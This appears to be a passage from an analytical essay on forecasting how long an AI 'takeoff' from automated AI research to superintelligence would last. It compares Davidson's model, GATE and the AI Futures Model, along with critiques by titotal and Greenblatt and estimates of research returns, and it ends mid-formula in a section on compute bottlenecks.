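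Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and accepted some of its points, but not its broader objections to the method. He agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve, and his next version allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. The AI Futures Project still prefers an accelerating curve because, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must reach infinity at some date. titotal replies that an infinite horizon, taken literally, makes no sense. Switching to a plain exponential curve in the AI Futures Model moved Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

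All of that concerns timelines, but the arithmetic that titotal objects to also applies to duration. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling after full automation took four months, any number of doublings would fit into 4 ÷ 0.3, or just over thirteen months, so it would hardly matter how many were needed to reach superintelligence. A forecaster who assumes that doublings keep getting faster by a constant proportion has therefore nearly assumed a takeoff of months, and needs separate evidence for that assumption.

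Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite complaint about GATE in a review for Epoch AI, published as *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE modeled how AI income pays for new chip factories better than earlier models did. But he found it unclear on the hardest questions, including how much better at research AI becomes with more training and whether very capable AI could build chip factories much faster. As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and he called them fatal. If he read it correctly, GATE cannot help us judge whether takeoff will last months or years, because this report defines takeoff as AI's progress from human to superhuman performance.

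Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and said several times that he might have misunderstood. The best defence of GATE is that Epoch AI didn't claim it would describe the period after full automation well. Davidson didn't claim that for his simulation either. His forecast of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence comes instead from a short argument about how much research AGI could do.

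### Changing the inputs

Even if everyone accepted Davidson's equations, they would still have to agree on what to put into them. His median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's post also gives the forecast he would make if his median were 10³¹, a hundred thousand times less:

| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | AGI needs 10³⁶ operations | AGI needs 10³¹ operations |
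|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Both columns measure takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the general economy. When Davidson counts only tasks in AI research, he gives takeoff a 10% chance of lasting less than a year at the higher requirement. Comparing that 10% with the 40% in the table would mix two definitions and double the apparent change, which is 15 percentage points under the same definition. That isn't enormous for such a large change of input, but the same change of input makes a takeoff of under three years likely rather than an even bet.

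Davidson's central estimate of takeoff length also changed as he refined the calculation. The simple version, without AI automation, gave eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more obstacles, raised that to twelve. Adding automation lowered it to five. When he drew inputs at random, he had to exclude combinations in which the gap between 20% and 100% was bigger than the whole distance to AGI, and this reduced the median to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduced it to three. Each change was sensible, but someone who doubts that AI research is unusually easy to automate, or that AI will speed it up much, can stop at an earlier step and get a longer estimate.

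The most important input is the size of the gap. Davidson considers factors from ten to a hundred million plausible, which would take from two to sixteen years to cross at his average speed without automation. The evidence for its size is indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, for a factor of about 100,000. Among humans, a brain 10% bigger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", in his words, Davidson gets 120 extra points for a brain ten times as big, which suggests a factor of only ten to a hundred.

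The commissioned reviewer objects that much of this evidence doesn't measure the relevant gap, which runs from the useful tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest. The difference in compute between a weak Go program and a strong one, for example, is little help in estimating it. The reviewer also points out that several of the estimates are minimums. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least a hundredfold and another that it is at least ten-thousandfold, then it is at least ten-thousandfold, and averaging the two underestimates the gap and therefore the length of takeoff.

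Davidson largely concedes the first point in his post, writing that most of the evidence for a small gap ignores the possibility that AI will be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. This possibility is also his main reason for giving takeoff a 40% chance of lasting more than five years. The reviewer thought a clever new technique might well make takeoff much faster than the model predicts, but that takeoff could be slower than Davidson expected if the model was right about how progress works.

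Trent Kannegieter, who presented another review to Davidson, gives five arguments for later median dates. These arguments concern timelines, so a reader could accept all five and still not know whether to forecast a longer takeoff.

The AI Futures Model is at least as sensitive. Its authors estimated how long each doubling of research speed would take compared with the last, if better taste were the only thing driving progress. The ratio had been about 0.7 in the *AI 2027* forecast. In the new model the median was 1.2, so each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings away and the first takes four months:

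- With a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about 13 months.
- With a ratio of 1.2, they take more than eight and a half years.

The second figure is too long as a forecast, because the full model also includes more chips and better coding. But the same group had crossed the dividing line in eight months without seeing a takeoff. Most of the change came from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. It also reported that the doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations, and that the ratio was at least as aggressive as before in 17%.

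Greenblatt had a different difficulty when he tried to enter his own views into GATE. Its 95th-percentile scenario, which should be more extreme than nearly all of the model's plausible outcomes, had a much less aggressive takeoff than his median forecast. He suspected that no setting of the inputs would reproduce his view. If so, GATE can't test his forecast, because it would produce the same range of results whether he was right or wrong.

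### Reproducing the past

In the commissioned review, the reviewer suggested starting Davidson's model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years of AI, but wasn't enthusiastic about the test because Davidson had probably already chosen some inputs to match those years. The years after publication provided a stricter test. Davidson's preferred inputs had put AGI at about 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With updated inputs, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The error was in the inputs and not necessarily in the equations, and it affected the forecast of when AGI would arrive. Faster growth in compute would also shorten takeoff in his framework, but nobody has observed a takeoff to compare with that result.

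titotal ran the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards. The model includes a speed-up from AI assistance, which the forecasters had set to about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. Going back in time, the multiplier fell well below 1, so that by titotal's calculation AI progress was supposedly 66% faster at the start of the simulation than it had been in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. titotal thinks they believed that setting the present value to 1.1 would make the model agree with this estimate, and overlooked what their equation implied about earlier years.

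This criticism has some bearing on duration, because the takeoff forecast also interpolated between multipliers to calculate the speed of research between milestones. The December 2025 model largely supports titotal's criticism. Its median date for full coding automation is three to five years later than before, and the accompanying explanation attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance. The old interpolation had a bug, and the earlier forecast had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find.

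A model that passed all these tests could still be wrong about duration. Until very recently, AI did only a small part of AI research. By Davidson's formula, automating 5% of the tasks speeds up research by between 5% and 17%, which would be hard to detect in noisy data on AI progress. A model in which doublings get faster after full automation could fit the data from 2012 to 2024 as well as one in which they get slower. Their predictions differ clearly only once AI does much of the research, which is the period forecasters want to know about.

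### Predictions that could fail

Some of the models' key quantities are hard to measure even in real time. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that he knows of no straightforward way to measure the collective ability of all AI systems at all cognitive tasks, and that most of the quantities in his model can't be measured easily today. Two people could therefore disagree for years about whether AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks.

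He does make predictions about economic output, which statisticians measure routinely. His best guess is that during the transition, one or two doublings of world output will each take a third or a quarter as long as the doubling before. No doubling since 1913 has been even twice as fast as the one before, so a correct prediction would be striking. But he warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities, so this test might come too late to help.

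*AI 2027* is much easier to score because it describes events month by month. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues re-evaluated their predictions and concluded that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman coder, due in March 2027, would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. They were grading their own work, but the result is impressive for a detailed scenario that many readers took for science fiction. The scenario was also faster than their median forecasts at publication, so a somewhat slower pace doesn't count against those forecasts.

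The events graded so far come from the period when human researchers still did most of the work, so the scenario's grade of about 80% doesn't mean that its one-year takeoff is also about 80% right. A rival scenario that was identical up to the superhuman coder but then had a six-year takeoff would have received the same grade. The likelihood ratio between those two scenarios is therefore 1, and a forecaster choosing between them shouldn't change her estimate of takeoff duration.

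The date when AI reaches a milestone can be indirect evidence of how long takeoff will last. In the AI Futures Model, some of the inputs that make AI better at research before full automation also make it better afterwards. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that got shorter at a faster rate than in the old *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Someone who trusted the model completely would therefore treat an arrival in 2027 as evidence that doublings will shorten this quickly, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

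Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, isn't sure he trusts it on this. He suspects that a later arrival might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would by then have vast numbers of chips for AI researchers to use. If he is right, an early arrival could be weak evidence for a longer takeoff. So *AI 2027*'s good grade should increase our confidence in its authors as forecasters of AI progress, but how much it should change a forecast of takeoff duration, and in which direction, depends on a model that they themselves doubt.

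The 2026 revisions have made the AI Futures Model's date forecasts easier to test. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In his simplest version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts Automated Coder in May 2028. If uplift has barely risen by the middle of 2027, that will be clear evidence against this forecast.

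The authors found that methods based on uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which they considered somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some support for those dates, but not for the model's equations for takeoff after that milestone. The three methods only determine how much effective compute is needed to reach Automated Coder, and the later equations are the same whichever method a user selects.

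### Checks by outsiders

The modellers deserve credit for openness. As Epoch AI describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, it programmed Davidson's model and put it on a website where anyone can enter their own inputs and see what changes. GATE and the AI Futures Model have similar sites, although Greenblatt found GATE's slow and confusing, and one of his simulations never finished.

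titotal's critique was possible because the *AI 2027* forecasters had published their code, which was only about 300 lines long. Reading it revealed a problem that the report had not made clear. The report described fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal found no trace of this curve in the code. The forecasters had simply entered their own estimates of the date, which differed considerably from the curve's. The report did list these estimates in a table, but titotal thought it still gave the impression that the model used the curve. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those estimates, and said he would correct the description. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't represent what the model produced. These mistakes were about timelines, but a similar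 mistake in a takeoff model would be just as hard to confirm without the code.

Outsiders can check whether a model's code works as described, but often can't check its inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift draws on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low; an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4; and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for research work as a whole. Outsiders can't repeat the survey or examine the private estimate. The inputs to the takeoff part of the model are even harder to check, because nobody inside the companies has measured them either. When the model came out, Kokotajlo said he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He also thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better estimates of the inputs.

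### A model as a check on judgement

The AI Futures Project makes a more modest case for building these models. It says that its forecasts weigh many arguments and that a model makes this weighing explicit. On this view, forecasters can use a model to check whether their beliefs are consistent and to see which ones the forecast depends on, but not to prove how long takeoff will last.

Takeoff models are useful for finding inconsistencies in people's beliefs. Suppose someone believes that software efficiency currently doubles once a year, that full automation would make research ten times as fast, that doublings don't get harder, and that superintelligence is ten doublings away. Together these beliefs imply a takeoff of one year, so she is mistaken if she also expects it to last five. Many people hold combinations like this without noticing.

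Models have also changed their makers' minds, which they could not have done if they only repeated what their makers already believed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he moved his forecast later, mostly because the new model gave a later date. The group said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had.

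Forecasts of duration, though, depended more on personal judgement. The model gives a 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, which Lifland raised to 60%. He did so because the model leaves out AI's effect on chips, and because he thought companies with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. He also thought the model's unknown flaws would tend to make takeoff slower than it predicts, but gave them less weight. A sceptic could accept the same simulations, give those flaws more weight and lower the figure to 26%. Neither would be misusing the model, which can't settle a disagreement about what it omits.

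So even on this defence, people who reject a model's assumptions shouldn't change their forecasts because of its headline number. But a particular argument or measurement that went into the model can still persuade them. Davidson seems to agree, since he wrote his post to explain the lessons he thinks hold even for readers who don't accept his framework.

The forecaster with the inconsistent beliefs still has to decide which of them to give up. She could accept that takeoff will last a year, or she could keep her five-year forecast and conclude either that superintelligence is much more than ten doublings away or that each doubling will be harder than the last. All three options are consistent with the arithmetic, so she needs evidence about how much harder software improvements get as researchers make more of them.

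## Returns to research effort

The results of most takeoff models depend heavily on how much harder software gets to improve as researchers make progress. Modellers describe this with two numbers from the economics of innovation. The first, λ (lambda), describes how much extra progress comes from extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes the pace only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The second, β (beta), describes how quickly good ideas become scarce. If β is 0.5, each time software doubles in efficiency, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of their previous pace.

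Let *S* stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and *E* for research effort. With *c* as a constant, the equation is:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

While people do the research, *E* rises mainly when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. *E* therefore rises in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

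Returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

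### How *r* affects duration

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes three months, λ is 0.6, and superintelligence is ten doublings away, or about a thousandfold gain.

| *r* | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 81% | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 93% | 22 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 100% | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 120% | 76 months |

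With an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates all the way to superintelligence, but takeoff still lasts almost two years. A forecaster who knew that *r* is above 1 could rule out the bottom row, but she still wouldn't know whether takeoff would last months or years.

How precisely she needs to know *r* depends on how long the first doubling takes. This table keeps λ at 0.6 and superintelligence at ten doublings:

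| First doubling | Under a year if *r* is above | Over three years if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 months | no value is high enough | 1.1 |

In the last row, ten doublings would take thirteen months even if ideas never got scarcer. In the first row, takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress slows slightly throughout.

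The length of the first doubling is therefore as important as *r*, but it gets much less attention. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) puts the current doubling time at roughly 4.5 months, counting only software improvements that make AI cheaper to train. It also estimates that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. If full automation increased research effort a hundredfold overnight, and λ were 0.6, progress would be sixteen times as fast and the first doubling would take about nine days. Ten doublings would then take seven months even with an *r* of 0.7. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that the new researchers never wait for chips to run their experiments on, but it shows that an *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee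 a takeoff of years.

The number of doublings needed to reach superintelligence is also a guess. If it were five and the first took three months, takeoff would last 10 months with an *r* of 2 and 22 months with an *r* of 0.7. If it were twenty, takeoff would last 16 months and 44 years, respectively. Uncertainty about the number of doublings therefore matters much more if *r* is below 1 than if it is well above 1.

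The equation does not help with that distance. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if *S* is efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He suggests treating the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that had higher returns.

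### Estimating *r* from the past

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If efficiency has improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

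In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for several areas of AI. They concluded that *r* was probably between 1 and 4, and that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill examined three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their best estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9.

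*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these and other estimates. The last column below shows how long ten doublings would take at each value, again assuming λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of three months.

| Data | Source | Best estimate of *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 45 months (25 months to 22 years) |
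| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 22 months (11 months to about 150 years) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21 months (14 months to 5½ years) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months (11 to 27 months) |

These ranges are far too wide to show whether a takeoff would last months or years. A 150-year takeoff is implausible, because companies would add chips long before then. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to today's AI, and its whole range is above 1, but that range still includes takeoffs both shorter and longer than a year.

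The estimates are so imprecise partly because steady growth provides very little information. If efficiency triples and effort doubles every year, each year gives the same ratio, so ten years of data amount to little more than one observation. Such data also can't separate λ from β. A forecaster needs both, because the length of each doubling depends on the difference between them. To measure them separately, researchers would need to see how progress responded when effort suddenly jumped or stalled.

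Research effort is also hard to measure. Counts of published authors leave out people who work in secret at companies, and a company's headcount includes people who do no research. If software efficiency triples each year, *r* is 1.6 when research staff doubles each year, but only 1.0 when staff triples. Estimates of recent staff growth at leading AI companies cover the whole range from doubling to tripling each year.

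Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year when every part of AI development is included. Tadepalli discusses an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Without those changes, efficiency grew 2.6-fold over the eleven years. If staff grew 2.3-fold each year, the tenfold figure gives an *r* of 2.8 and the 2.6-fold figure gives 0.1.

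The Gundlach result matters because companies rapidly increased computing power throughout the period these estimates cover. Some innovations may have been useful only because training runs kept getting bigger. In a takeoff driven by software alone, the number of chips stays roughly fixed, so such innovations might stop coming. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the historical estimates of *r* too high. Ho and Whitfill found a similar problem when they looked at company staff instead of published authors. Their estimate of *r* was about 1.3, but it fell below 1 once they treated chips as a separate input to research.

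Other errors could make the estimates too low. As Chan and colleagues note, most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also assume that a more capable AI is worth a proportionally larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. And they use the cost of training an AI to reach a given level, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can use depends more directly on the cost of running them. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for training and running costs.

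Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. That seems right to me about both sides' evidence, since the same weaknesses prevent the data from establishing an *r* of either 2 or 0.7.

### Ideas can get scarcer while progress accelerates

Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is the best-known evidence for diminishing returns. It found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

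Evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find shows only that β is above zero, which every model discussed here already assumes, though people often cite it as a reason to expect a long takeoff. Over roughly four decades, the research workforce for chips grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so *r* was roughly 5, which is high. If better chips had supplied all the extra researchers, progress in chips would have accelerated dramatically even as ideas became harder to find.

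The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas apply a similar argument to AI. They show that although AI progress has sped up, each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. However, to show that progress would slow after full automation, they would need to find that β is larger than λ.

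The fact that each gain takes more effort than the last doesn't by itself show that progress will slow. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to an AI's score, and *r* is 2, so effort must rise by 41% for each doubling. Each point then takes more effort than the one before, but if the number of AI researchers doubled with each doubling of efficiency, they would easily keep up.

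### The strength of today's loop

Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, how much extra effort adds to software efficiency, and how much extra efficiency adds to capability. If the product of these three effects is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

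The parameter *r* measures how much software efficiency grows with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because software efficiency, research staff and chips have all been growing roughly threefold each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and calculate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself, or about 15% per point. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency would therefore raise research productivity by about half, which is too little for the acceleration to sustain itself.

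By this calculation, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, but the conclusion is sensitive to *r*. If we replace Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, and today's 9% is already enough. The two values aren't strictly interchangeable, since Cunningham and colleagues count chips for experiments as part of research effort, but the example shows how little we can conclude from the data. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also think the 9% has been rising.

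Naam is much more sceptical. Using the best current data, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By his estimate, it has 10–20% of the strength required, compared with 60% for Cunningham and colleagues. If the rest of their calculation is right, Naam's figure requires each ECI point to add only 1.5–3% to research productivity, or *r* to be only about 0.2 or 0.3.

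An *r* that low is hard to reconcile with the record. If research effort has tripled each year, an *r* of 0.25 would mean that software efficiency grew by about 32% a year, not threefold, unless more computing power produced most of the measured gains. More plausibly, AI still adds little to research productivity. That would probably change as AI took over more of the work, so evidence of a weak loop today, such as Naam's data on research tasks, bears mainly on timelines. Naam himself expects AI to become able to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. To support that doubt, he needs a low *r* after full automation as well as a weak loop now.

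Cunningham and colleagues describe a different way an acceleration could fail. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total only by half, so progress stops there unless AI learns to improve the other process too. They call this a growth spurt. A company in the middle of one would measure a high *r* and might conclude that superintelligence was months away, just before the gains ran out.

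The narrow capabilities that help with AI research differ from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Research on algorithms gives quick and clear feedback, so AI might improve at it explosively without becoming much better at tasks where success is harder to check. Since superintelligence requires AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks, takeoff could last years even if software efficiency doubled every few weeks.

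### After full automation

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's data to calculate what would happen if AI did all the research. Averaging across the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the last. Starting from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

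Their λ deserves more scrutiny than their *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to an explosion. Most economic models cap λ at 1. If we keep *r* at 1.4 but set λ to 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last instead of 76%. With a first doubling of three months, ten doublings take 19 months instead of 12. So two forecasters could agree about *r* and still disagree about whether takeoff would last longer than a year.

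On the other hand, starting from today's doubling time is cautious because it leaves out any sudden increase in effort when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people. The 17-month estimate could therefore be too long or too short, and Chan and colleagues present the evidence as preliminary.

Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. AI can progress by becoming able to do more of these tasks, or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both. The tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and as AI takes on more of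 them, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks unless efficiency also improves.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work AI couldn't do before. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, above the required 1, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, which corresponds most closely to *r*, the return is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

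When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. It would be an even worse estimate of the chance that takeoff lasts months, because the simulations count any sustained acceleration as an explosion, however gentle. With an *r* of 1.07 and a λ of 0.6, software efficiency would have to double about 85 times before progress was ten times as fast. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, it would have to double only eight or nine times. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation and leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, so it is more relevant to whether progress accelerates before full automation than to how long takeoff lasts after it.

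Much of the gap between an *r* of 1.07 and one of 1.4 comes from the choice of efficiency data. Tadepalli thinks the right measure is the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. Used alone, this measure gives an *r* of 1.36, almost the same as Chan and colleagues' value. But the data cover few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines them with three estimates of training efficiency, including Gundlach and colleagues' very low estimate. In the model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

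Ord questions the standard equation, in which any *r* above 1 makes software infinitely efficient at a finite date. He shows that growth can be faster than exponential without efficiency ever becoming infinite. Suppose progress is twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and so on. If the first doubling takes three months, the first ten take about ten months and the first thousand take about thirty. Proving that infinite growth is impossible therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff of months.

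Ord's other main result supports a longer takeoff. Growth can reach infinity only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, from one generation of AI to the next, shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the earlier example with an *r* of 2, the tenth doubling takes two weeks. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, so either AI researchers would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or the later doublings would take longer than the equation predicts. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the quantity 1 + λ − β. His dividing line is 1 as well, but his other values aren't comparable with the ones here.)

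### Estimates that would favour months or years

The most informative estimate of *r* would come from an experiment inside an AI company. Ho and Whitfill propose several, including giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and chips, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. If that is still too expensive, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

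An experiment could measure λ and β separately. To find λ, a company would give some teams eight times as many AI researchers as others, with the same number of chips. If the larger teams progressed 3.5 times as fast, λ would be 0.6. To find β, it would keep a team's size and chips fixed while the team doubled the efficiency of its software three times. With a λ of 0.6, the results would mean:

| Team's pace after three doublings | β | *r* |
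|---|---|---|
| 54% of its original pace | 0.3 | 2 |
| 35% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.7 |

These outcomes differ enough that even a fairly noisy experiment could distinguish them. The company would need to repeat the experiment at several scales and on different parts of AI development, in case the first result reflected a temporary burst of progress or a method that works only on small models.

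An *r* reliably above about 1.5 would favour a takeoff of months if the first doubling also took two months or less. An *r* reliably below 0.9 would favour a takeoff of years if the first doubling took three months or more, because ten doublings would take over three years. An *r* between 1 and 1.5 with a three-month first doubling would also favour years, because ten doublings would take 17 to 30 months. Progress would still hold steady or accelerate throughout.

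Another estimate of *r* from published papers should move forecasts much less than a company experiment with fixed chips. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to takeoff lasting months or years. She thinks a study of published papers has a 60% chance of finding an *r* above 1.5 if takeoff will last months, and a 45% chance if it will last years, because growth in computing power can inflate the estimate. That finding would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and should raise her probability of "months" only to 57%. If the company experiment had a 60% chance of giving the same result under "months" and a 15% chance under "years", that result should raise her probability from 50% to 80%.

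## Limits that could stretch takeoff to years

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, months to train each new model, and data to train it on. If one of these stays scarce while the number of AI researchers multiplies, it becomes a bottleneck, and takeoff could last years even if *r* is above 1. The argument has four premises:

1. AI progress depends on some input that doesn't grow along with AI labour.
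2. More or better AI labour can't replace that input.
3. The shortage holds back progress before AI is far beyond human level.
4. AI can't expand the supply quickly.

All four premises must be true of the same input, but one such input is enough, so someone who refutes the argument for chips still has to refute it for data. Suppose each premise has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. A given input then has a 24% chance of stretching takeoff to years. With four independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Real candidates overlap, since a shortage of chips also slows training, so the answer would lie between 24% and 67%.

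The first premise is weak because few inputs to AI progress stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold each year. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But these efficiency gains don't help if experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, better algorithms make research and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion.

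Critics of the second premise reply that researchers short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. A key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* is whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach's experiments suggest that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for such improvements because their companies kept adding chips. If companies stopped adding chips, researchers might look for improvements that don't need large scale.

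The third premise would also fail if a shortage came too late to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which expects that a software-driven acceleration could run for some time before a lack of chips stopped it, and knows of no good estimate of how far it would get. The fourth premise might fail because an AI that outperforms the best human engineers could design better chips and build factories faster than people can.

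### How well labour replaces chips

*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* notes that earlier discussions of compute bottlenecks used a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

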